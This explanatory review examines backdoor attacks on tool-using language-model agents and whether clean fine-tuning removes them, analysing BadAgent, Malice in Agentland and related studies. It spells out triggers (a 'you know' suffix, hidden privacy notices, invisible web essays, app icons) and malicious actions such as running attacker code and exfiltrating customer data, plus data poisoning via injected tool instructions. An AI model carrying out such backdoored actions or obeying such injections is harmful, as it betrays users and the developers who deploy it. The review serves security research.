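# Persistence of backdoors in tool-using language-model agents after clean fine-tuning

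## What are backdoored agents and clean fine-tuning?

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in steps, reading the result of each action before taking the next. A backdoored agent behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input. It then takes a harmful action that someone trained into it, such as sending a file of passwords to an outside server. Clean fine-tuning is further training on examples that contain neither the pattern nor the harmful action.

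Backdoors and clean fine-tuning can both be involved when a company adapts a model that someone else trained. The company controls the fine-tuning but has to trust the original training. If fine-tuning reliably removed backdoors, they would threaten only those who run the model unchanged, but if it does not, the company may release a backdoored model as its own product. Experiments since 2024 have found results ranging from almost complete survival of backdoors to almost complete removal.

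### How a model becomes an agent

A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called a scaffold or harness, carries out the actions it requests. The program describes the available tools to the model, looks for a tool call in the model's reply, runs the call and adds the output to the conversation. In a common design called ReAct, the model also writes a line or two of reasoning before each action.

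For example, a user might ask an agent working at the command line to delete one outdated file from a directory. The model reasons that it must first see what the directory contains, and issues a command to list the files. The scaffold runs the command and returns three file names. The model then issues a command to delete the outdated file, and the scaffold returns no error. The model lists the directory again, finds two files left, and reports to the user that the job is done. A trajectory is the record of the whole run, including the instructions, the actions and everything the environment returned.

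*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop mathematically. At each step, the model draws its next thought and action from a probability distribution that depends on the user's request and all earlier thoughts, actions and observations. Anything already in the record can therefore change the next action, including text that a stranger wrote into a file the agent opened.

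### How developers retrain a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. For an agent, the examples are trajectories of tasks done well. At each token (a word or piece of a word) in a trajectory, training compares the model's prediction with the actual next token. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, count the loss only on tokens the agent wrote, because the agent has to choose commands but doesn't need to predict their output.

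Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers train an adapter instead. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices, whose product is added to a weight matrix. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. After training, the developer can keep the adapter separate or add it permanently to the original weights.

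In task-reward reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task without an example to copy, a program scores the outcome, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The studies here use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training compares each attempt with the group's average. If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, training makes the actions in the two successes more likely and those in the two failures less likely. If all four score the same, the comparison has no effect. Zhan and colleagues give a software agent 1 for fixing the problem, a fraction for an unsuccessful patch that resembles the correct one, and 0 for no patch. Whatever else the agent does during the attempt does not affect its score.

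### Backdoors and how researchers count them

A backdoor is a link, learned in training, between an input pattern called the trigger and a malicious action, which is the tool call, command or click that the attacker wants. Attackers can plant the link with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of normal examples and poisoned ones in which the malicious action follows the trigger. Zhan and colleagues pair each poisoned example with a copy that lacks the trigger and shows the normal action, so that the model learns to tell the two apart.

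The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test cases in which the agent takes the malicious action. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of trigger-free cases in which it takes that action. An attacker wants a high ASR and an FTR near zero, since an agent that misbehaves without the trigger soon gets caught.

Suppose a tester has 100 cases with the trigger and the same 100 without it. Before fine-tuning, the agent takes the malicious action in 94 of the triggered cases and 2 of the clean ones, so ASR is 94% and FTR is 2%. The developer then fine-tunes the model on clean data, and the tester runs all 200 cases again. The agent now takes the malicious action in 31 of the triggered cases and none of the clean ones, so ASR is 31% and FTR is 0%. The backdoor's persistence is the attack success that remains after later training, in this case 31%. ASR has fallen by about two thirds,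 but the attack still works for someone who can place the trigger repeatedly.

With only a hundred cases, a count of 31 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 23% and 41%, and a count of 0 with a true rate of up to about 3%, so changes of one or two points mean very little. Studies also measure attack success rate (ASR) differently. Yang and colleagues judge the whole run, while Zhan and colleagues stop a recorded run partway, let the model produce one continuation and check whether it contains the malicious command. ASR can also fall because retraining has damaged the model's ability to call tools at all, so a separate measure of how many ordinary tasks the agent completes is needed.

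### Where the trigger sits and what it changes

With a chatbot, the attacker has fairly few choices, because the trigger goes in the user's message and the harm appears in the answer. An agent's run has many more places for both, and Yang and colleagues classify attacks by these places.

In what they call a Query-Attack, the trigger is in the user's request. They tested this with a shopping agent that searched only for Adidas products whenever a customer asked for sneakers. A backdoored agent can also delay the malicious action. In the file-deletion job above, it could first list the directory, as any other agent would, and then delete everything in it.

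In an Observation-Attack, the user's request is innocent and the trigger is in something the agent reads. The shopping agent searches the whole catalogue as it should, but if Adidas sneakers appear in the results, it buys them even if another pair suits the customer better. For a coding agent, the equivalent trigger is a comment in a source file. This version is worrying because the attacker doesn't need access to the user, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.

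Both of these change the final result, while a Thought-Attack changes only the intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to route translation jobs through one particular tool. The tool's operator would have seen the text, but the translations were still correct, so someone who checked only the output would have found nothing wrong.

Their shopping experiments, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, also suggest that the location of the trigger affects how readily a model learns to link it to the malicious action. With 50 poisoned examples and about 350 ordinary ones, the ASR was 100% for the trigger in the request and 78% for the trigger in the search results. With five poisoned examples, the figures were 37% and 17%. The agent without a backdoor scored 9% in the search-results test because it sometimes bought Adidas anyway. When agents without a backdoor sometimes take the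 malicious action too, an ASR of 9% after retraining might mean that the backdoor is entirely gone. The baseline for uploading a password file is close to zero, because an agent is very unlikely to do that by accident.

### Two meanings of persistence

Text that enters an agent's context tends to stay there. If a poisoned search result or stored note arrives at step two, the model reads it again at steps three, four and five, and it can affect what the model does at each one. Some researchers call this persistence. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for it, with agents that answer questions, write code, use websites and drive a simulated car. The benchmark inserts triggers into an agent's plans, retrieved memories or tool output while the agent is running, and records how far the effect spreads.

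For agents running on GPT models, they report "persistence" of 43.58% for attacks through planning, 77.97% through memory and 60.28% through tools. These figures are average attack success rates within single runs. No one retrained the models between planting the trigger and testing it, so the figures don't show whether a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning. From here on, persistence means survival of later training.

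### Why developers retrain models made by others

Training a capable model from scratch is very expensive, and many good ones are free to download. A report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies adopt Chinese-made models because they are inexpensive, customizable and competitive with leading American systems. The committees also point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which then carry the original's training and behaviour with no disclosure of its origin.

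The coding assistant Cursor is one example. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that reads and edits files, runs shell commands, and searches code and the web. Its developers compared existing models on how well they knew coding, predicted Cursor's own code, and tracked a program's state, and on how efficiently they would run. They chose Kimi K2.5, a 1.04-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They continued its pretraining on a large body of text that was mostly code, gave it a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and then ran reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. The reinforcement learning updated all the weights rather than training an adapter. The score on Cursor's internal benchmark rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2.

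Cursor's parent company disclosed only after launch that the model was built on another company's base model, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Moonshot confirmed this in a post that described an authorized commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). The next version, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor's own additional training made up 85% of the compute budget, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Cursor was considering dropping Chinese models over geopolitical risk.

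Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 as an example of the workflow and do not allege that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. Their hypothetical attacker supplies the starting model, knows roughly what kind of agent the developer will build, and can plant a trigger in places such as a public code repository, but never sees the developer's training data. Composer 2 received far more retraining than the models in their experiments, which have between 3 and 30 billion parameters.

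### Why clean fine-tuning might erase a backdoor, and why it might not

Neural networks often lose abilities that new training data does not exercise, because training on that data changes their weights. A backdoor seems likely to fade this way, since clean data contains no examples of it. Clean fine-tuning could also weaken a backdoor more directly. A trigger may be one short comment in thousands of words of context, and the rest of that context closely resembles the clean examples. Training that makes the correct next command more likely in those similar contexts should also make it somewhat more likely when the trigger is present, and the malicious command less likely. Researchers had tried clean fine-tuning as a low-compute remedy for backdoors in language models well before anyone tested it on agents.

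On the other hand, clean data contain no examples of the trigger followed by good behaviour, so training on them never directly penalises the link between the trigger and the bad behaviour. A well-made backdoored model also already behaves properly on clean inputs. Where it gives the correct token a probability of 99%, the loss is about 0.01, which puts little pressure on the weights to change. The attacker's choice of trigger matters because ordinary data may contain it. An honest set of shopping examples may well include people buying sneakers, with normal behaviour attached, and would then train directly against the Adidas backdoor (strictly speaking, such data would no longer count as clean for that trigger). The attacker can avoid this risk by using a strange string of characters in a code comment as the trigger.

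Reinforcement learning can miss a backdoor in the same way. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the agent never takes the malicious action during training, so the reward cannot discourage it. Even if the trigger did appear, an agent that leaked a file and then fixed the bug would receive the full reward if only the fix were scored. The 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors for writing vulnerable code could persist through reinforcement learning aimed at safety.

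Neither line of reasoning is enough to predict how large its effect should be, because that depends on how much training on clean tasks disturbs the weights that carry the backdoor, which nobody can deduce from the definitions. BadAgent was one of the first attempts to measure this in agents, using shell and shopping tasks much like those described here.

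## What did the first retraining experiment on shell and shopping agents find?

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in three small open models, fine-tuned the models again on clean examples, and found that the attacks worked about as often as before. Average attack success stayed at 98% on command-line tasks and fell from 95% to 94% on shopping tasks. Wang and colleagues called the attack "extremely robust" to fine-tuning on trustworthy data, but they used very little of that data. By the arithmetic below, they used about 58 clean trajectories for the command-line agent and about 105 for the shopping agent.

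In the paper's scenario, an attacker takes a model that already works as an agent, trains a backdoor into it and publishes the weights. The attacker needs no access to anyone's computers and only has to make the model attractive enough to download. Most of the paper's experiments concern people who run the model unchanged, while the retraining test concerns those who fine-tune it first.

### Triggers in requests and triggers in web pages

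Wang and colleagues use two kinds of attack, which correspond roughly to Yang and colleagues' Query-Attack and Observation-Attack. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into a request, which requires a way to message the agent, such as a company's public help service. In a passive attack, the attacker puts the trigger in a web page or shop listing.

The active attack targeted an agent that manages files and user accounts at a Linux command line. The trigger is the phrase "you know" at the end of a request, and the malicious action is to download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

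To plant this link, they altered trajectories of successfully completed tasks. One of their examples opens with general instructions and a solved problem, in which the agent counts the files in a system directory. They left this part unchanged. The user then asks the agent to list the files in the home directory that belong to the administrator and that other users can read. They added "you know" to this request and inserted an extra turn before the agent's original first step. In that turn, the agent writes that it has detected the trigger and must therefore download an additional file, and its command fetches and runs the attacker's program. An invented reply from the operating system follows, with the message that the server has been attacked. The trajectory then returns to its original course. The agent lists the home directory, narrows the list to the administrator's files and then to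 those that others can read, and gives the correct answer.

An agent that learns from such examples still does what the user asked, so its answer doesn't reveal the backdoor. Anyone who read the log would notice it, though, because the written reasoning explicitly mentions the trigger. The solved problem at the start may also matter, because it shows normal behaviour without the trigger, much like the clean copies that Zhan and colleagues pair with their poisoned examples.

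The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated online store. Wang and colleagues inserted a fake $10,000 product into the search results. In their example, the customer wants a wireless earpiece for less than $130. The agent searches sensibly, reasons that the fake product seems to fit the requirements, and buys it instead of the earpiece.

In the third task, Mind2Web, the agent navigates websites. It receives a page's code, a goal and a list of possible next actions, and picks an action. The attacker adds a button to the page's code but hides it from human visitors, and the agent learns to click it. In the experiment the button did nothing, so the page stayed the same and the agent could keep clicking it indefinitely. On a real site, such a button could start a phishing attack or run code that mines cryptocurrency.

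Agents would not normally do any of these things, and the three models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on every task before the attack. Unlike in the Adidas test, even a low ASR after retraining would therefore show that some of the backdoor remained.

### The models and their training data

All the trajectories came from AgentInstruct, a public dataset that Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) built in *AgentTuning*, mostly using GPT-4, to teach open models to act as agents. For the command-line tasks, they asked GPT-4 to invent problems, each with a reference solution and a script for checking answers. A second copy of GPT-4 then attempted the 647 problems, and they kept the 195 trajectories whose answers matched the reference. For WebShop they kept 351 of 1,485 trajectories, again only those with full marks. Mind2Web was so difficult that they accepted partial success, and kept 122.

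These numbers are small, and the trajectories are short. Command-line and WebShop trajectories average just under four turns each, and each Mind2Web trajectory is a single decision. The whole dataset has 1,866 trajectories across six kinds of task.

Zeng and colleagues created AgentLM by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 models on a mixture of AgentInstruct and general conversations. Wang and colleagues attacked the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, along with ChatGLM3-6B, which has about 6 billion parameters and a different architecture.

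The experiment used two variants of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, rather than the full model. AdaLoRA puts more of its limited number of added weights in the parts of the model where they help most. QLoRA saves memory by compressing the original weights during training. Training took between two and eight hours on one consumer graphics card, depending on the model, so an individual could have carried out the attack at home.

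### How easily the backdoors took hold

With QLoRA, the attack success rate was between 91% and 100% for every combination of model and task. With AdaLoRA, it was between 85% and 100%, and the command-line agents had the lowest rates, at 85%, 85% and 90%. The false trigger rate was zero throughout.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the backdoored agents could still perform their normal tasks, using the follow step ratio, which is the share of correct steps the agent takes, excluding the steps the attacker wants. On clean command-line requests, the original models scored between 67% and 71% and the backdoored ones between 61% and 72%. Some scores changed more. AgentLM-13B, for instance, rose from 69% to 92% on Mind2Web after an AdaLoRA attack, but that test set seems to have held only 13 cases, so the rise probably amounts to three more correct clicks.

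They then repeated the planting on ChatGLM3-6B with less poisoned data, using two common methods of training an adapter. With AdaLoRA, the command-line ASR fell from 85% to 70% and then to 35% as the stated share of poisoned data went from 100% to 60% to 20%. The other two tasks were less sensitive, with ASRs of 86% for WebShop and 91% for Mind2Web at the lowest share. With QLoRA, the share made almost no difference, and the same data produced a command-line ASR of 100% each time.

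It is unclear, however, how much of the training data was poisoned. Wang and colleagues write that they poisoned 50% of it in the main experiment, but their comparison of poisoning shares lists exactly the same scores under 100%. The main experiment may have used only poisoned trajectories, or the labels may be fractions of the poisoned half, in which case "20%" means 10% of the training data. They used 80% of each task's trajectories for training, so the lowest setting for the command line would be about 31 poisoned trajectories on the first reading and about 16 on the second. The attack needs few poisoned trajectories on either reading, but the proportion it needs can't be determined from these figures.

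Wang and colleagues stress that they used no more than 500 poisoned examples, but they could hardly have used many more, since the largest of the three tasks has 351 trajectories. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that, because the main experiments poisoned half the fine-tuning data, they show that an attacker needs few examples in absolute terms, but not that poisoning a tiny fraction of a huge training corpus would work.

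### The retraining test

For the retraining test, Wang and colleagues divided the data differently, using 50% of each task's trajectories to plant the backdoor, 30% for clean fine-tuning, 10% for testing with the trigger, and 10% for testing without it. No trajectory appeared in both the backdoor set and the clean set. They used QLoRA for both the attack and the clean fine-tuning. They ran the test on the command-line and shopping tasks but not on Mind2Web, so they did not test here whether the hidden-button backdoor survives.

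They also varied whether the defender knew which of the model's weight matrices the attacker's adapter had altered. A defender who trains the same matrices directly changes the weights that carry the backdoor. One who trains different matrices leaves those weights unchanged and can only counteract them from elsewhere in the model. Real defenders usually don't know which matrices an attacker changed, so Wang and colleagues tested both cases.

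The table gives the ASR, in percent, before and after clean fine-tuning, as Wang and colleagues report it.

| Task and defender's knowledge | ChatGLM3-6B | AgentLM-7B | AgentLM-13B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line, attacked layers known | 95.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 98.3 → 100.0 |
| Command line, attacked layers unknown | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 95.0 → 90.0 | 98.3 → 96.7 |
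| WebShop, attacked layers known | 100.0 → 94.4 | 91.7 → 91.7 | 91.7 → 97.2 | 94.5 → 94.4 |
| WebShop, attacked layers unknown | 100.0 → 97.2 | 91.7 → 91.7 | 94.4 → 94.4 | 95.4 → 94.4 |

The ASR never fell below 90%, and it rose in two of the twelve comparisons. Knowing which layers had been attacked brought no clear benefit. The false trigger rate stayed at zero, so testing the retrained agents without the trigger would still not have revealed the backdoor. Wang and colleagues concluded that clean fine-tuning does not effectively mitigate this kind of attack.

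### Twenty test cases and thirty-six

The percentages look more precise than they are, because the test sets were probably small. The scores fit test sets of 20 command-line cases and 36 WebShop cases, which are a tenth of the 195 and 351 trajectories, rounded up. Every command-line ASR in the paper is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 cases, and the WebShop scores of 91.7%, 94.4% and 97.2% match 33, 34 and 35 out of 36.

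Counted this way, no model gained or lost more than two cases. WebShop had 102 successes out of 108 both before and after the clean fine-tuning, and the apparent drop in its average from 94.5% to 94.4% comes from averaging rounded numbers. Over all twelve comparisons, the agents took the malicious action in 323 of 336 triggered cases before the clean fine-tuning and in 322 afterwards.

Wang and colleagues say their figures are means of five runs. If the runs varied, a mean over 20 cases could be any whole-number percentage, yet the command-line ASRs are all multiples of five. The runs may have agreed almost perfectly, or these figures may come from a single run. Either way, rerunning the same 20 cases would provide little evidence of how the agent handles other requests.

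A score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 83%, and a score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with anything from about 68% to 99%, so the test could easily have missed a drop of five or ten points in one model. But it was large enough to detect a large drop. If clean fine-tuning had cut the true ASR to 50%, the command-line agents would have taken the malicious action in about 10 cases out of 20, and none of them did so in fewer than 18. The pattern also holds across three models and two quite different triggers.

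The small test sets are a bigger problem for the claim that the backdoor is stealthy. Zero false triggers in 20 clean cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. The clean test set also doesn't show how often honest users would type the trigger phrase, because it only measures how often the agent misbehaves when the phrase is absent. People do end sentences with "you know", and a backdoored command-line agent might well attack a user who did.

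### Why so little clean data may have changed so little

The small amount of retraining limits the result far more than the number of test cases does. The defender retrained on thirty percent of the data, which is about 58 trajectories for the command line and 105 for WebShop, or roughly 225 and 390 turns. The attacker had used half the data to plant the backdoor, about 98 and 176 trajectories, so the defender had only three-fifths as many examples. Zeng and colleagues had turned Llama 2 into an agent with 1,866 trajectories, about thirty times as many as in the clean command-line set, plus a large body of ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues don't report how many times they went through the clean examples or how large the training steps were, so it's hard to say how much the retraining changed the weights.

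The scores on clean tasks suggest that the retraining was mild. On command-line requests without the trigger, the average follow step ratio rose from 64.7% to 68.1% when the defender knew which layers had been attacked, and was 65.4% when the defender did not. On WebShop it rose by less than one point in both conditions. Developers fine-tune a model to change how it works, but these models worked much as they had before, so it is not very surprising that the backdoors survived.

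Two of the three models, both versions of AgentLM, had also seen the clean examples before, which made retraining a mild test of their backdoors. Zeng and colleagues made AgentLM by training Llama 2 on AgentInstruct, the dataset from which Wang and colleagues took their clean trajectories. Familiar examples produce little loss, so training on them changes a model little. The attack training in between may have disturbed what the models had learned from these examples, but a developer's private data would normally be less familiar to them. ChatGLM3-6B did not come from the AgentTuning project and its backdoor survived too, so familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

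The BadAgent backdoors were also about as strong as they could be, so clean fine-tuning might have weakened them considerably without a detectable change in the ASR. Suppose a model gives the malicious action a probability of 99.9% when the trigger is present, and fine-tuning lowers this to 95%. The expected number of successes in 20 cases falls from just under 20 to 19, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but the loss on the malicious action rises about fiftyfold, from about 0.001 to about 0.05. Wang and colleagues counted only whether the agent took the action, so their results can't show whether the backdoors were untouched or gradually disappearing.

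The experiment tested only one small amount of clean data, so it doesn't show whether more would remove the backdoor. Measuring the ASR with increasing amounts would have helped. If the ASR stayed flat from 58 trajectories to several thousand, that would be strong evidence that clean fine-tuning doesn't work, while a slow decline would suggest that it works given enough data.

The choice of QLoRA also matters here. Even with the smallest share of poisoned data, the QLoRA backdoor worked 100% of the time on the command line, compared with only 35% for AdaLoRA. Retraining seems more likely to remove a backdoor that works a third of the time, but Wang and colleagues never retrained a model with one. They also didn't try updating all the weights, as Cursor did in its reinforcement learning for Composer 2, instead of training an adapter.

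The experiment suggests that training only an adapter on a few dozen clean examples is unlikely to remove a strong backdoor from a downloaded agent. Some developers will fine-tune this way because it is cheap and easy. The experiment is only weak evidence about whether a company could remove such a backdoor by retraining the model on thousands of trajectories.

### How others have used the result

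Later papers have mostly repeated the finding without giving the amount of clean data. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes clean fine-tuning as having had limited efficacy against BadAgent. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ASR showed almost no decline. It adds that the models were small, that there were only three tasks and that Wang and colleagues tried only defences based on training data, but it doesn't mention how little clean data there was or that the retraining covered two of the three tasks. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as evidence that agent backdoors can survive further fine-tuning on trustworthy data.

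That is a fair description of what happened, but all these citations lead back to the same 20 command-line cases and 36 shopping cases. A reader who sees the claim in several surveys could easily think several groups had found this independently.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested models above 13 billion parameters and that effective defences they didn't know of might exist. They suggested looking for anomalies in the agent's input, or cleaning the weights more thoroughly by distillation, which means training a fresh model to imitate the suspect one.

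Li, Liang and colleagues came closer to a second test in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025). They retrained a backdoored database agent on up to 3,000 samples and still measured an attack success rate of at least 93%, but the samples were ordinary chatbot conversations rather than agent trajectories. Results differed when agents were retrained on thousands of clean agent examples. Attack success stayed above 90% in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025), while Zhan and colleagues saw it fall from 100% to between 7% and 20%.

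## Do backdoors in tool-calling and browsing agents survive thousands of clean examples?

Backdoors survived in *Malice in Agentland*, where Boisvert and colleagues retrained backdoored customer-service and web agents on far more clean data than Wang and colleagues had used in BadAgent. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% for the customer-service agent after as many as 5,000 clean examples, and at 100% for the web agent. The figure of 5,000 is somewhat misleading because only 70 of those examples came from the kind of task tested, and the training was gentle. Backdoors in agents that operate a phone or computer screen also mostly survived clean fine-tuning, but one kind of backdoor in a small model largely disappeared.

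### What the agents do and what they leak

The customer-service agents work in τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records. For example, a retail customer might want to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle for an easier one. The policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity and check that the order is still pending. The retail part has 500 training tasks and 115 test tasks, and the airline part has 50 test tasks.

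The trigger is a privacy notice with a reference code in the customer record that a lookup tool returns. The notice looks like ordinary legal boilerplate. The backdoored agent then sends the customer's name, address, email, payment methods and order numbers to an outside server. In one sample trajectory, it then completes the exchange, explains the refund and asks whether the customer needs anything else.

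Boisvert and colleagues ran the web agents on 165 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses simulated websites. The agent reads each page as an accessibility tree, a simplified text version of its contents. The trigger is a long, bland essay about accessible web design, placed in an element that human visitors can't see. When the agent reads the essay, it sends the user's goal to an outside server. To make this possible, the researchers had to add calls to outside services to the agent's list of actions. An attacker targeting an agent that could only click and type would need a different malicious action.

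The ASR includes only runs in which the agent read something containing the trigger. If a customer-service agent never opens the customer's record, it never reads the trigger, and the run doesn't count as a failed attack. The published percentages and error margins imply that this rule excluded more than a quarter of the airline runs. The share of all conversations that leak data would therefore be somewhat lower than the ASR.

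### How little poison was enough

For τ-bench, Boisvert and colleagues had Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model attempt the 500 retail training tasks ten times each. They kept about 4,000 successful trajectories, added poisoned ones, and trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the mixture. When 5% of the data was poisoned, or about 200 trajectories, the larger model leaked data in 99.7% of triggered retail runs and the smaller one in 47%. At 25%, the smaller model also reached 99.7%. The lowest share they highlight, 2%, was enough for an attack success rate above 80%.

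In WebArena, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an ASR of 99% with 5% poisoned data and 100% with 25%, but only 40% with 50%. The drop came from how the researchers chose which checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) to test. They picked the one that completed the most ordinary tasks, as a developer would. Other checkpoints from the same training run had an ASR of 100%. A developer unaware of a backdoor can therefore weaken it greatly just by choosing a different checkpoint, so it is risky to judge persistence from a single one.

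The poisoned models' task scores would also give a buyer little reason for suspicion. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of retail tasks before any fine-tuning and 39.1% after training on half-poisoned data. The same model trained only on clean data completed 41.7%, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions could be due to chance.

### How poison gets into data the developer collects

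An attacker can poison training data without supplying a dataset. Developers often train a smaller model on records of a strong model working through tasks. If the strong model visits a website or uses a tool that the attacker controls, the attacker can put instructions there, and any run in which the strong model follows them becomes a training example.

In the τ-bench version of this attack, the attacker controls what looks like a compliance-logging tool. Its output contains an instruction to send the customer's details to a remote server, and the strong model treats this instruction as a compliance requirement. In the WebArena version, a page contains hidden text requiring AI agents to register their goal with an outside service before they can see the content.

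Such trajectories made up 5% of the τ-bench training data and 2.3% of the WebArena data. After training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on τ-bench and 92% for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on WebArena. The training accounts for much of this effect, since the same injections succeeded in only 17% of cases on one benchmark and 41% on the other before fine-tuning. The injected instructions themselves might account for some of it, because models without a backdoor sometimes obey them too.

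This also complicates clean fine-tuning as a remedy. A developer who collects new trajectories to remove an old backdoor has to trust every site and tool the strong model used to produce them, or the new data may introduce another backdoor.

### Retraining on clean data

To test persistence, Boisvert and colleagues took models they had trained on data that was 50% or 25% poisoned and retrained them on clean data only. They retrained the full model, except in a smaller experiment with adapters. Both poisoned shares are well above what the larger models needed to learn the backdoor, so this test, like BadAgent's, is of strong backdoors.

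The customer-service model had learned its backdoor on retail tasks and was tested on 25 airline tasks, each run three times. The clean sets contained 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. Each included the same 70 airline trajectories, and the rest came from Glaive, a public dataset of function-calling conversations. The attack success rate (ASR) of the 3-billion-parameter model remained above 90%, while its success on ordinary airline tasks improved. In WebArena, the clean set was a cleaned version of the poisoned data. The Llama model's ASR stayed at 100% there, and it also improved at its tasks.

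They plot the results at successive checkpoints and give exact figures for the adapter experiment, which used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and smaller clean sets. The table compares these figures with scores for the original model and for the backdoored model before clean fine-tuning.

| 7-billion Qwen model on airline tasks | Task success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no backdoor | 12.0% | not measured |
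| Backdoored, before clean fine-tuning (all 50 tasks) | 16.7% | 98.1% |
| After 500 clean examples, 70 of them airline | 18.7% | 100% |
| After 1,000 clean examples, 70 of them airline | 17.3% | 100% |

The false trigger rate was zero in both retrained models. With three runs of each of 25 tasks, 18.7% is 14 successes out of 75 and 17.3% is 13. The backdoored model already completed about one task in six, so the clean data barely improved it. As in BadAgent, this suggests that the retraining was mild. If the trigger appeared as often as before, the ASR of 100% comes from about 53 triggered runs, which is compatible with a true rate of around 93%.

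Before clean fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model leaked data in only 54.6% of triggered airline runs, because the backdoor it had learned on retail tasks carried over imperfectly to airline tasks. After clean fine-tuning, its reported ASR was above 90%. Boisvert and colleagues don't explain the gap. The 70 airline examples may have taught this small model to handle airline records much as it handled retail ones, including by responding to the trigger, in which case clean data made the backdoor stronger. Or the two tests may have differed in some other way, since one used all 50 airline tasks and the other only 25.

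### Why 5,000 examples may be fewer than they seem

The airline trajectories make up 7% of the smallest τ-bench set and 1.4% of the largest, because going from 1,000 examples to 5,000 adds 4,000 Glaive conversations and no airline tasks. The experiment therefore shows that the backdoor survived a large amount of general function-calling training. It is much weaker evidence about whether the backdoor would survive training on 5,000 airline customer-service trajectories.

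That difference matters because clean data probably weakens a backdoor mainly in contexts that resemble the clean examples. The trigger sits in a customer record, which the agent reads while following a company's policy in a long conversation. Seventy of the clean examples show good behaviour in similar situations. Counting only those, the experiment is about the same size as BadAgent's command-line test, which had about 58 clean trajectories.

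The training was also gentle. Boisvert and colleagues went through the clean τ-bench examples twice, with steps a tenth as large as those they had used to plant the backdoor. For the largest set, they updated the weights roughly 310 times. Zhan and colleagues, whose retraining removed most of the attack's success, made 3,000 updates. The gentle setting is realistic because developers often avoid large steps, which can damage what a model already knows. But a developer who wanted to remove a backdoor could train much harder.

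The WebArena test is harder on the backdoor because its clean examples use the same websites, page format and kinds of goals as the examples that planted the backdoor. The hidden essay may be the only difference between a triggered page and a clean one. If training on correct behaviour in near-identical contexts were enough to overwrite the malicious action, the ASR should have fallen here, but it didn't fall at all.

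In another respect, however, the WebArena test makes it easier for the backdoor to survive, because the model had probably seen most of these clean pages before. Its original training data mixed clean and poisoned examples. To make a poisoned example, the researchers copied an ordinary page, added the trigger and changed the action, so the model may even have learned the correct action for the same page. Retraining on such familiar data may have changed the model little, as with the two versions of AgentLM in BadAgent. A better test would use thousands of new trajectories from the same websites, which would be relevant but unfamiliar.

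Boisvert and colleagues expect reinforcement learning based on task success to leave such backdoors in place as well. They tried a detector that examines a model's weights, but it flagged nearly every harmless task.

### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents receive a screenshot of a phone or computer and reply with an action, such as a tap at particular coordinates. Their models have a vision part, which processes the image, and a language part, which interprets the instruction and produces the action. In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) list many published backdoors for such agents but describe defences as scarce. At least three of the attack studies test clean fine-tuning.

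In *AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the icon of an ordinary app in a phone notification, so an attacker can activate the backdoor by sending the victim a message through that app. The agent is trained to give a different malicious response to each of several icons. For example, a Discord message makes it tap a chosen point on the screen, and a TikTok message makes it declare its task finished. Clean fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate from 90.2% to 86.4%.

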